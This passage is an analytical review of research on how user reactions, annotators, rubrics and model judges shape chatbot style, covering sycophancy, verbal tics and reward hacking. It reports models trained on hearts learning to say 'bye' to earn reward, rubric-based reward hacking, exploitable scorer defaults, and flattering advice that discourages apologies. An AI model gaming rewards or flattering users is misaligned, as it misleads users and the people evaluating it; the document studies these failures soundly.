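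Liu and colleagues found a much higher rate when they labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand. In 30 of them, the user's second message contained feedback. Much of the gap probably comes from their definition of feedback, which includes every rephrased request and every request for missing information. GPT-4 also found only 48% of the dissatisfied messages when Shi and colleagues checked it against human annotators. The 9.1% is therefore probably too low, but 34 conversations are too few to establish a rate near 90%.

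Very little of this feedback concerns style. In 50 conversations that annotators examined closely for Shi and colleagues, 7% of the reasons for dissatisfaction were about style, 19% were factual errors and 50% were requests to revise the answer. Some of those requests may also have been about style, since the category would include "write that again, less flowery". The style category covers preferences such as bullet points over paragraphs, so complaints about irritating phrases would make up only part of the 7%. The conversations were with older versions of ChatGPT, whose habits differ from those people complain about in 2026.

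This doesn't mean that users are happy with the style. Someone who wants a working formula and gets one after a paragraph of praise has little reason to complain about the praise. They may scroll past it each time.

Posts on Reddit or X can capture that accumulated annoyance, because people write them after reading many answers. Nobody knows what share of users these posters represent, but heavy users are probably overrepresented. If a phrase appears in 2% of answers, someone who reads 10 answers a week sees it about once every five weeks, while a programmer who reads 100 a day sees it about twice a day and is much more likely to recognise it as a habit. A company could easily check whether heavy users complain more by comparing their complaint rate with that of occasional users.

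A developer might reasonably give extra weight to complaints from heavy users, who have seen more of the model's writing. But heavy users may also want something different from the model than other users do. A terse style that suits a programmer could seem cold to someone asking about a bereavement, and that person is unlikely to post on a programming forum.

Readers' language backgrounds matter as well. In *Model Style Is So Cringe*, a teacher's essay about writing classes, some international students respond to warnings about "model language" by saying that this is how they learned to write academic English. They had used abstract, formal phrasing to show competence, and other people now take it as a sign that a machine wrote the text. The teacher doesn't conclude that the old style was better, since the students often found more concise styles of their own after studying the language closely.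 Still, the people who mock the old style online presumably didn't work hard to acquire it. The raters from the Global South who preferred texts with AI buzzwords, described in the first section, may have had a similar education to the students.

### How people can hate flattery and still reward it

Public complaints suggest that people dislike flattery, but in experiments they rate it highly. The best evidence for these high ratings is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which reports two preregistered experiments on advice about personal conflicts.

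In the first experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. Each read an AI answer that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the second, 800 participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that was either sycophantic or not. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

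The flattery made participants rate themselves as more in the right, by 62% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. It also reduced their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 10% respectively. A developer who optimised for these quality ratings would therefore train the model to give worse advice.

The ratings and the complaints may conflict because they come from different people. An average can rise even if a large minority objects. In the second experiment, sycophancy raised the quality rating by about 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. That would happen if, for example, two thirds of people rated a flattering answer one point higher and the remaining third rated it 0.6 points lower. The people who rated it lower could still fill a forum with complaints.

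The same person can also change their mind about a flattering model after using it repeatedly. Being told that you acted reasonably is pleasant, especially if you had doubts, but by the twentieth time you may have noticed that you get the same reassurance whatever you did, which makes it worthless. Cheng and colleagues couldn't see whether this happens, because their participants judged only one answer or one conversation. An experiment could test it by randomly assigning people a flattering or a frank model for several weeks and asking for ratings throughout. If the flattering model's ratings started higher and then fell below the frank model's, developers would know to discount early ratings.

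People may also complain about the flattery they recognise while rewarding the flattery they don't. "Great question!" is easy to spot, but Cheng and colleagues studied a subtler kind, in which the model endorses what the user did, as in "Your actions make sense. You did what is right for you." This can look like a fair assessment to the user. In their first experiment, the effects of sycophancy held whether the answer sounded human or machine-like. A company could therefore delete every compliment, satisfy the people complaining on Reddit, and leave the more harmful behaviour in place.

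All three explanations could be true at once. The third is the most worrying because waiting longer or asking more users wouldn't fix it. Users would have to compare the advice with something outside the conversation, such as the other person's account of the quarrel.

### Training on hearts and thumbs

Han and colleagues tested the effect of training directly on reactions, using a controlled comparison that OpenAI's account of GPT-4o lacks. They built a reward model from a million examples, 10% of which had received a heart, to predict how likely an answer was to get one. Then they trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but gave the predicted hearts a weight of 0 in the first, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third.

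Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users. The version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000.

The side effects were much larger. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% and then 2.8%. If those rates held across the test, the most heavily optimised model said "bye" in about 20,800 more answers per million while gaining 280 hearts. Not all the hearts came from the goodbyes, since the model's tone also became more cheerful. The model sometimes said goodbye on every turn when a user typed gibberish. One heart-trained model answered a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you."

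This happened because, in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. A heart on a farewell may well be thanks for the earlier conversation, but the reward model credits the farewell itself. Both heart-trained models also wrote about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which makes sense if training rewarded ending the conversation.

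The helpfulness score fell by about 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. That seems a very poor trade for 280 hearts in a million answers, although Meta might reply that each heart stands for many pleased users who didn't press anything. Han and colleagues offer some support for this. Among new users, a 10-point increase in the share of messages given hearts on the first day went with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same increase went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. But people who like a chatbot will both react to it and come back, so the figures don't show that earning more hearts makes anyone stay.

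The 9.7% gain is also less certain than it looks, because the significance test treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many prompts and leave many hearts. The reported interval runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million, so a modest correction for this could widen it to include zero. The 28% gain is much more certain.

Before this training, the reward model had looked excellent. Across 10 earlier models, its average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. But none of those models had been trained directly for hearts, and a score that is a good guide to such models can still be a poor training target. For example, "Bye" had been a harmless sign of a happy conversation, but once a model was trained on the score, it could earn reward by saying it.

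Training on a different signal would probably produce a different tic. Nie and colleagues also predicted whether a user would send another message within 10 minutes. Training a model on that signal would reward keeping the conversation open, perhaps by ending each answer with an offer. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes how such offers can also distort evaluation. By suggesting easy follow-up tasks ("If you want, I can also..."), a model can shift users towards requests it handles well. This raises its average score even if it has not improved on any single request.

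Nie and colleagues trained 15 versions of Meta's social chat models and, after the public launch, tested eight of them live for seven days each. The main reward came from annotators' preferences, and user signals played a smaller part. The optimisation failed outright in version 12. The reward model trained on user traffic scored the new answers higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, yet activity per active user fell by 2.9% and the share of users who were active barely changed. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored the new answers higher only 43.7% of the time. This is *overoptimization*, in which pushing a measured score too far worsens the quality it was meant to represent.

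Version 12 also used far more emojis, which Nie and colleagues describe as looking templated and inauthentic when overused. But emoji use had begun rising with version 11, whose activity per user went up by 18.2%, so a week of engagement data showed no sign that users disliked them. Someone can enjoy a lively new character during a seven-day test and perhaps tire of it only later.

### Training on what users say next

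Users can explain what was wrong with an answer in a follow-up message, but not with a thumbs-down. Shi and colleagues used such messages to build 20,281 preference pairs. In the main version, the losing answer in each pair was the one that had annoyed the user. GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want, such as concise and direct answers, and wrote a winning answer to match.

Training on these pairs raised the score of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a model compares answers and the scores are corrected for length. Training on UltraFeedback, a set of prompts with preferences chosen by GPT-4 without user feedback, raised it to 32.5%, so most of the gain didn't depend on users. Across three models and two ways of producing the answers, the user feedback beat UltraFeedback in five of six comparisons, by a modest 1 to 4 points.

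Liu and colleagues were more sceptical. They first tried training models to favour answers that users had praised and avoid those they had criticised. This lowered the score of one small model, Vicuna, on WildBench, a test with long and complex requests, from 26.0 to between 21 and 24, depending on the source of the conversations. Praise was a questionable guide because many of the prompts that led to it in Chatbot Arena conversations were attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and users were congratulating it for complying.

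Liu and colleagues then used the content of the criticism by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers to address the user's objection and training Vicuna on the rewrites. With conversations from WildChat, Vicuna scored 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, compared with 6.38 when it was trained on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from scratch without seeing the objection. On WildBench, training on the rewrites gave the lower score, 23.4 compared with 28.0. Liu and colleagues suggest one possible explanation: the model learned to guess at unspoken wishes, which helps with vague questions but does harm when the instructions are already clear.

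The dispute is partly about who should judge the result. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied that user feedback improves answers but model judges fail to detect the improvement. They asked two models to improve answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without, and the smaller one in 53% with and 26% without. When only the version with feedback had fixed the problem, a strong model judge chose that version 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. The judge tended to favour edits to style over corrections of substance.

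This is a serious problem for anyone who uses model judges to decide whether user feedback helps. But the percentages for real conversations deserve some caution, because another model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and its agreement with human annotators was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On artificial errors with a known correct answer, agreement was 0.81, and feedback still raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also improved individual answers without training a model, so their results don't show that the judges caused Liu's weaker training results.

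Other researchers skip the separate judge during training. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show a model its conversation again, this time with the user's next message included, and calculate how likely it would now be to write each token of the original answer. Each token gets a score:

A = log(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

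Suppose a model had a 20% chance of opening with "Great", but only a 2% chance once it has seen the user reply "skip the compliments". The score for that word is log(0.02/0.20), or about −2.3, so training makes that opening less likely. The tokens in the useful part of the answer might score near zero. This could suit complaints about tics very well, because training would penalize the offending words and leave the rest of the answer alone.

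Researchers trained four small models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations. On AlpacaEval 2, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% and Qwen3-4B from 37.9% to 46.1%, but Qwen3-4B got slightly worse at hard maths and coding prompts. These benchmarks don't measure overused phrases, so whether the method reduces tics remains untested. The models also learn nothing from irritated users who close the window without commenting.

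A change that one user asks for can also annoy another. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort feedback into points that should apply to everyone who asks the same question and points that reflect one person's taste, such as wanting a vegan version of a pasta recipe. The model put 47.9% in the first group, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. "Stop using em dashes" would be hard to sort this way because it is a matter of taste, but a developer may want to change the default if enough people share that taste.

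### People who skew votes and feedback

Reactions are rare, so anyone who reacts constantly has a lot of influence. If the average user puts a heart on 0.1% of messages, someone who puts one on every message contributes as many hearts as 1,000 average users with the same number of messages. One person might do this out of enthusiasm, but a group could do it deliberately to make a model adopt a certain tone or opinion. A system that counts hearts without checking who gave them would treat the result as popular demand.

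Training on follow-up messages carries a similar risk because the user supplies text as well as a judgment of the response. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that their method was robust to irrelevant follow-ups, such as a change of subject. But a false correction is relevant to the conversation, so their finding is little evidence that the method is robust to users who deliberately try to teach the model something untrue.

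Chatbot Arena's main protection against rigged votes is that visitors vote before they learn which models wrote the answers. A distinctive style weakens this protection, because anyone who knows a model's usual phrases or layout can often guess which answer is its own and vote accordingly, whether out of loyalty or for money. When models are closely ranked, it doesn't take many such votes to change their order. If a model has won half of 10,000 comparisons, 300 additional wins raise its win rate to 51.5%, which could be enough to move it above the next model. Limits on votes per person and checks for unusual voting patterns make manipulation harder, but a group of people who vote normally most of the time would be difficult to detect.

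Developers can also win votes without cheating, by giving visitors the long, heavily formatted answers that tend to impress them. In 2024 the Arena introduced an adjustment called style control to deal with this. Its ratings come from a statistical model of who beats whom, and the adjustment adds style to that model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + c·d))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, d is the difference in style between their answers, and c is the effect of style on voters, estimated from all the votes. The style features are length and the use of headings, bold text and lists. If voters generally prefer longer answers, c is positive, and a model that wins with long answers gets less credit for its wins.

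The adjustment can only correct for features that someone has thought to count, so flattery, a dramatic one-line ending or "It's not X, it's Y" would still raise a model's ranking if voters liked them. It may also overcorrect for length, since some answers are longer because they contain more. It changes only the ranking, so a developer who trains on the raw votes will still teach the model to write headings.

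### Defences against gaming

The simplest defence is to give user reactions little weight. Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes at a weight of 0.1, though "bye" still became almost three times as common. They suggest, but didn't test, rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness. This would allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation and discourage one in the middle.

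Nie and colleagues went further and stopped using predicted reactions as a direct reward. They now use them as an additional score when choosing which answers to keep as training examples. This limits how much the model can optimize for predicted reactions, since they only help to choose among a few answers that Meta's models have already written. They also treat a reward model's preference for a new version as a warning sign once it exceeds 65%. The three versions after the failed one stayed below that limit and did better with users. A warning threshold is sensible, but the 65% figure comes largely from one failure, and another company's reward model could go wrong at a lower one, such as 58%.

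Discarding ambiguous reactions should also help. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a system that first checks whether a user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result. It ignores silence, sarcasm and thanks for the effort, and scores the rest from 0 for a wrong answer to 100 for an exactly right one. A rule like this might have excluded many of the goodbyes that misled Meta's model. But most conversations then contribute nothing, and people who state their verdicts plainly gain even more influence.

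Nie and colleagues have the most practical method for tics. They measure features such as length, emojis and phrases like "I feel like..." in the answers that annotators chose and in those they rejected. If a phrase is much more common in the chosen answers, training is likely to make the model use it more, so they can adjust the data before training. They also drop pairs in which the two answers differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model has to learn from other differences.

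In one experiment, researchers removed all emojis from the text the reward model saw, so it couldn't reward them directly. The average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the model copying emojis from earlier turns of the conversations used as prompts. A developer who blames the reward for a tic may therefore miss its actual source.

The team then built a filter that removes or thins out overused phrases in the example answers and the prompts. Before the filter, "OMG" appeared in 4.1% of answers and "mind blown" in 3.2%. Afterward, repetitive phrases fell by 60% in live traffic. Nie and colleagues don't report which expressions the model used instead.

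## Annotation and rubrics: what raters and model judges reward

A developer can't tell from thumbs or heart ratings which part of an answer a user disliked. Paid annotators can mark the specific words, but their labels cost far more than clicks, and two annotators who dislike the same phrase often give different reasons and want different replacements.

### From a dislike to a label

A developer can turn complaints about style into data by asking annotators to mark the offending words (a *span*), choose the fault from a list, score how bad the text is, and rewrite the span. The rewrite is especially useful for training because the original and the rewrite form a preference pair that differs in little except the fault, whereas two independently written answers may differ in many ways.

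*Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024) had professional writers identify and edit faults in AI-generated prose. Eight people trained in creative writing first edited 200 generated paragraphs and described each problem in their own words, which produced about 50 labels. The researchers merged these into seven categories: cliché, unnecessary exposition, purple prose, poor sentence structure, lack of specific detail, awkward wording and inconsistent tense. Eighteen writers then used the list to edit 1,057 paragraphs, mostly literary fiction, generated by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. They made 8,035 edits and needed a category outside the list only 10 times.

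Three writers each edited the same 50 paragraphs. One paragraph contained the phrase "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", and all three objected to it:

| Writer | Words marked | Fault named | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The whole phrase | Cliché | "The numbers stared back" |
| Second | From "glaring" onwards | Cliché | "barreling over one another as they raced to some unseemly height" |
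| Third | The whole phrase | Unnecessary exposition | Deleted |

A model trained on the first writer's edits would learn to write more plainly. The second writer's edits would teach it to look for a more unusual image, and the third writer's would teach it to leave the detail out.

The passages the writers marked in the 50 paragraphs overlapped by 0.57, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. The figure fell to 0.23 when the named fault also had to match. Some of that drop reflects passages with more than one fault rather than disagreement, since a tired simile can be both a cliché and unnecessary. But it suggests that the writers' annotations better support a reward for removing marked passages than one for removing clichés in particular.

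The writers scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing, but didn't rate the severity of individual faults. One writer's median score for the unedited text was 7 and another's was 2, so the researchers had to put everyone's scores on a common scale before comparing them. A developer who skipped this step would partly train the model on which writer happened to score each paragraph.

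Other writers thought the edits improved the text. Twelve of the 18 ranked three versions of 200 paragraphs they hadn't seen before. They put the version edited by a writer first 65% of the time and the original last 60% of the time. The version edited by a language model, which followed examples of the writers' work, came in between. Whether a writer or the model had picked the passages to change made almost no difference, so the model's main weakness was rewriting them.

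### Expert edits as a reward

A follow-up, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), trained reward models on the edited paragraphs. It tested them on 4,729 comparisons of writing quality from five collections, four judged by experts and one by visitors to Chatbot Arena. Averaged over the five collections, the best reward model agreed with the human choice 74% of the time, compared with 64% for OpenAI's o3 and 41% for GPT-4o, which is worse than guessing.

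The 74% average slightly overstates how well the reward model judges quality. In one collection, every comparison paired a human text with a generated one, and the reward model got 99.8% of them right. Pangram, which detects AI text and does not judge quality, got 100%. Without that collection, the reward model's average falls to 68%. The reward model had still learned more than how to detect AI text, because it also agreed with the experts on 67% of comparisons between two human texts, while Pangram agreed on 47%.

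The researchers then had a language model produce 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts, and used the reward model to pick the best. Nine professional writers preferred the chosen version to both the draft and a randomly selected edit. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point, but 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. A developer could therefore discard pairs with close scores. The study didn't test training a model against the score for thousands of steps, which would give the model many more chances to find ways to raise the score without improving the writing than picking the best of 20 edits does.

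One possible shortcut is to invent details. About 30% of the writers' insertions and replacements in the 2024 data changed the meaning of the text. In an example that Chakrabarty and colleagues use to illustrate the method, the generated paragraph describes regular visits to a restaurant with the narrator's father, and the edit adds that the visits began when the narrator's mother died. Adding a detail like this improves a story, but in a work email it would be a fabrication. A reward model that learned from fiction to score specific details highly might reward made-up ones in any kind of writing.

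Experts and the public also want different things. On the 1,959 Arena comparisons, the reward model trained on expert edits agreed with the voters 51% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4o agreed with 55% of these votes, but with only 38% of the comparisons based on expert edits. The Arena votes are noisy and cover a wider range of tasks, so taste may not explain the whole gap. But the experts were an unusual group, aged 26 to 35 and recruited through American writing programmes, who followed the literary rule "show, don't tell". Someone who asks for help with a condolence letter may well want the feeling stated outright.

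### When annotators disagree

Critics often call poor generated text "slop". *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) collected definitions of the term from 19 people working in fields such as journalism, linguistics and philosophy, and reduced them to seven faults: low information density, irrelevance, factual errors, bias, repetitive or templated structure, incoherence, and problems of tone. Three professional copy-editors then marked these faults in news articles and short answers to search queries. All three read 45 of the articles and 10 of the answers.

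Depending on the pair of editors, between 64% and 80% of the spans one marked overlapped with the other's. But they hardly agreed at all on whether a text as a whole was slop. The usual measure of this kind of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The editors called 36% of the articles slop on average. Two people who applied the label at random at that rate would agree about 54% of the time (0.36² + 0.64²), so a kappa near zero means a pair of editors agreed about that often. The three pairs of editors had kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. Shaib and colleagues point out that kappa can look too low when one label is much rarer than the other, but an alternative measure that allows for this gave only 0.07 to 0.21.

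A reward model trained on such verdicts would have almost no common standard to learn. It might copy whichever editor had labelled the most texts. Hiring more raters helps if the disagreement comes from independent mistakes. If each rater picks the better of two texts 60% of the time, the majority of three raters is right 65% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 85%. But if half the raters like terse prose and the other half like warm prose, a larger sample only measures the split more precisely. The developer then has to choose between the two styles or train the model to adapt to the user.

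Marked spans are safer training material than overall verdicts, although texts with more marked spans were more likely to be labelled slop. Raters' criteria also varied with the type of text. Tone, density and relevance mattered in the news articles, while factual errors and poor structure mattered most in the short answers. A single "slop score" for both would therefore penalise the wrong things in at least one of them.

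People can agree much more closely when they have precise criteria. In *iRULER* (2026), two university writing tutors scored essays with an explicit rubric, and the agreement between their total scores was 0.96, where 1 is perfect. A model judge's agreement with them was 0.88 with the rubric and 0.76 without it. These results are encouraging, but two tutors who have marked essays for years already share many conventions. Raters can also agree almost perfectly on the things a rubric lists even if it leaves out what annoys readers.

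### Whether raters cause the tics

Annotation may also contribute to the habits users complain about. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), the study with raters from the Global South mentioned in the first section, looked for evidence of this in two stages.

They first compared two versions of a small Llama model, one from before and one from after the training that includes learning from human preferences. Both versions continued 9,853 medical abstracts written in 2020. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The later version used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier one, and all but one of them were also more common than in the real abstracts. The earlier version used "nuanced" only about once in the whole sample, so the size of that increase is imprecise, but the later version's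 hundred or so uses are very unlikely to be due to chance. But Meta had also trained the later version to follow instructions and behave safely, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of preferences.

In the second stage, the researchers tested the preferences directly by generating many versions of the same abstracts and pairing those with many of the suspect words with equally long ones that had few. They recruited 400 participants, 90% of them from Africa, and excluded nearly half, mostly for failing attention checks. In the remaining 4,039 choices, participants preferred the version with more suspect words 52.4% of the time.

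This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The main significance test treats every choice as independent, although each person made as many as 20. A second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between texts, gives the same 52.4% but with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That puts the result only about one and a half standard errors above an even split. Juzek and Ward report this second result as highly significant, but their test compares the preference with 0% when it should compare it with 50%.

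The word "nuanced" is also a puzzle, because it had risen more than any other word in the first stage, yet these participants seemed to dislike it. They chose the version with more suspect words in 54.5% of comparisons without "nuanced", but in only 46.6% of those where that version contained it. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out and put people off, as "delve" had in earlier research. (They had removed "delve" and 20 other notorious words from this experiment.) If raters' taste caused the rise of "nuanced", the people who rated answers for Meta must have liked the word, perhaps because it had not yet become a cliché.

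Even a real preference could have several causes. Raters tend to be young, they may speak a variety of English in which these words are more common, or they may be skimming and taking learned vocabulary as a sign of quality. A developer could address the first two causes by recruiting a wider range of raters, but would have to give raters more time to address the third. Boggia thinks the "not X, but Y" construction probably also comes from human ratings, along with the marketing copy in models' training data, but admits to inferring this without comparing models before and after preference training. A later section covers how a slight preference could grow into a large habit.

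### How reward models exaggerate what raters like

A reward model can add distortions of its own. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to make it longer, turn it into a list, or add jargon, flattery or vague claims. It then rewrote the result without that feature, so that both versions had been rewritten. For each of the five features, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority view with the choices of four reward models and three model judges.

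On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of raters 39.4% of the time, and on jargon and vagueness more than half the time. On lists, they disagreed only about 15% of the time. The models preferred the list in 89.5% of cases, and most raters preferred it too, at least when they compared just two answers. Errors in modeling raters' preferences therefore can't fully explain the bullet points that users are tired of.

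Jargon is a clearer case of exaggeration. In a sample of the reward models' training data where only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models favored jargon much more strongly, plausibly because technical terms often come with real expertise and are easier for a reward model to detect than the expertise. When the researchers added jargon to an answer without adding knowledge, the reward models still favored it, though people had little reason to.

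Model judges erred more than people did on flattery. They chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated sycophantic advice highly, but the flattery here was much cruder, as in "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", which may explain why people were indifferent to it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models. They took the losing answer from an existing preference pair, rewrote it to add one of the faults, and trained the reward models to score the original winner above the rewrite. Disagreement with people fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but only 3 for length. It rose for lists, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for flattery, from 40.6% to 44.4%. Before the correction, the reward models had favoured lists about as much as people did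 and flattery less, so reducing those preferences moved them further from human judgement.

So developers should check whether a reward model overvalues a habit before penalising the habit. Users can be right that a model flatters too much even if its reward model isn't the cause, and correcting the reward model could then create a new fault. No one in the experiment trained a language model with the corrected reward models to see how its writing changed.

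### Why developers use model judges

Model judges are attractive mainly because they cost less than human judges. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid writers $100 for a batch of 25 paragraphs, or $4 each, and a batch took about three hours. Training requires far more judgements. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code using 256 answers per update for up to 500 updates, or as many as 128,000 answers. At $4 each, paying writers to judge that many answers would cost about half a million dollars, and training would have to wait for them after every update.

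Code comes with tests that a computer can run. When Li and colleagues used a model judge instead of these tests to decide which practice tasks were good enough for training, their smaller model's average score was 25.0 instead of 34.0, not far above its starting score of 21.0. Prose has no such tests, so a developer who uses a judge has nothing equally reliable to check it against.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

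judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in a judge's scores tends to cancel out over many answers, but bias doesn't. If the judge gives higher scores to long or flattering answers, a model can raise its score by writing longer or more flattering answers, which may be easier than writing better ones.

One such bias is a preference for text that sounds like a model. A developer who trains on a judge with this bias rewards the model for writing that way. One language model preferred a generated restaurant scene to one by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature, and praised the generated scene for its emotional depth. In the collection that compared human writing with generated writing, where experts favoured the human text, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with the experts only 7.5% of the time. The bias isn't inevitable, since o3 agreed with them 68%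 of the time on the same collection, but o3's agreement was only 41% on the comparisons based on expert edits.

Using several model judges doesn't solve the problem if they share a bias, because their agreement can then be mistaken for reliability. In *HoWToBench* (2026), the writing scores from five model judges correlated well with each other, but the scores from two of the five correlated very poorly with those from human experts.

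Some validation studies are more favourable. *R2-Write* (2026) reports that three experts agreed with about 90% of the scores that model judges gave to 100 stories and reports. But the experts saw each score and the judge's reasons before deciding whether they agreed. Accepting a score of 7 out of 10 is much easier than arriving at it independently, so this figure probably overstates how well the judges would predict the experts' own scores.

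Model judges also have trouble finding the exact words that people object to. When Shaib and colleagues asked GPT-5 about one fault at a time, it marked at least one span in 80% of articles, close to the editors' 82%. But on average, the editors had marked only about 16% of the text that GPT-5 marked for a fault. The models that Chakrabarty and colleagues tested on fiction came closer, with an overlap of up to 0.46, compared with 0.57 between writers. This may be because florid similes are easier to find than irrelevant sentences in a news report.

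### Writing a rubric for prose

A rubric gives the judge narrower questions. In the common form that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe, each item has a weight, and an answer earns the weight of every good quality it has and every fault it avoids:

reward = (weights of good qualities present + weights of faults absent) / (sum of all weights)

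Suppose a rubric for feedback on a draft gives 6 points for identifying the main weakness, 2 for suggesting a specific change and 2 for avoiding undeserved praise. Feedback that does the first two but includes undeserved praise gets 8 out of 10, and the same feedback without the praise gets 10. If the developer leaves out the third item, both versions get full marks, so training on these scores wouldn't favor the honest one.

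Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions, using rubrics that rewarded it for including particular content and had no items for faults. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less concise, relevant and accurate. The experiment didn't involve complaints about style, but the result resembles a familiar complaint about answers that include everything and are tiresome to read.

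The quality of the judge also matters. The researchers used three stronger models to check the rubric items that the training judge newly credited. During training on medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a better and much more expensive one. In about a third of all wrongly credited cases, the item had several requirements and the answer met only some of them. "Be warm without flattering the user" is therefore a risky item, because a judge may award the points for warmth alone. Splitting it into two items would help.

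Small technical choices can also let a model earn reward without writing better. *Writer-R1* (2026) creates rubrics for open-ended writing tasks, adds up the item scores and divides by the maximum. If the scoring fails, the answer gets a default reward of 0.4. A model whose answers usually score less than that would get a higher reward by writing something the scorer can't process. There is no evidence that this happened, but leaving such answers out of training would remove the incentive.

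*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defective rubrics before training begins. It also describes Rubric Dropout, another team's method, which removes some rubric items at random at every training step. That should make it harder for the model to exploit the wording of one item, but it can't penalise a tic that was missing from the full list. Li and colleagues instead align their rubrics with human experts, which could fill such gaps if the experts dislike the same things as the users.

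### Sycophancy in real conversations

Model judges can also look for a fault in past conversations. The sycophancy rates in the first section (9% overall, 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality) come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, and about 38,000 of those it kept were requests for advice on what to do in the user's own life. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. Anthropic's staff checked a small subset by hand, but the post doesn't report how often they agreed with the grader. Given how much people disagree about slop, the differences between topics are probably more reliable than the exact rates.

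Anthropic used the findings in training. It concentrated on relationships because they come up much more often than spirituality. They made up 12% of the conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 / 0.09). Users also pushed back more often on this subject, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15% elsewhere, and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when they did. The company therefore wrote artificial conversations in which users criticised Claude's first assessment or supplied a lot of one-sided detail. Claude produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed its constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave.

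So the reward covered more than the sycophancy classifier's four criteria, which makes it less likely that the model simply learned to pass the test. But Claude models did both the grading and the testing, and they may miss the same problems.

Claude Opus 4.7, one of the first two models trained on this material, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new data contributed, because many other things changed between the two models. The test was deliberately hard, because the new model had to continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, as if it had written the earlier replies itself. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Opus 4.6 if that model had written some of the sycophantic replies. The conversations also came only from users who had pressed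 the feedback button.

A more serious limitation is that the test looked for only one kind of error. A model that contradicted every user would do very well on it, and Opus 4.7 is the model that Bram Cohen first found argumentative. That may be a coincidence, but Anthropic could check by adding conversations in which the user's objection is correct and counting how often Claude refuses to concede.

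## Counting overused patterns in model text

Copy-editors who disagree about whether an article is slop should still agree on how many times it contains "this matters". Counting also takes little effort, so researchers can apply it to thousands of texts. But to show that a model overuses a phrase, they also need to know how often people use it.

The *overuse ratio* makes that comparison:

overuse ratio = frequency in model text / frequency in human text

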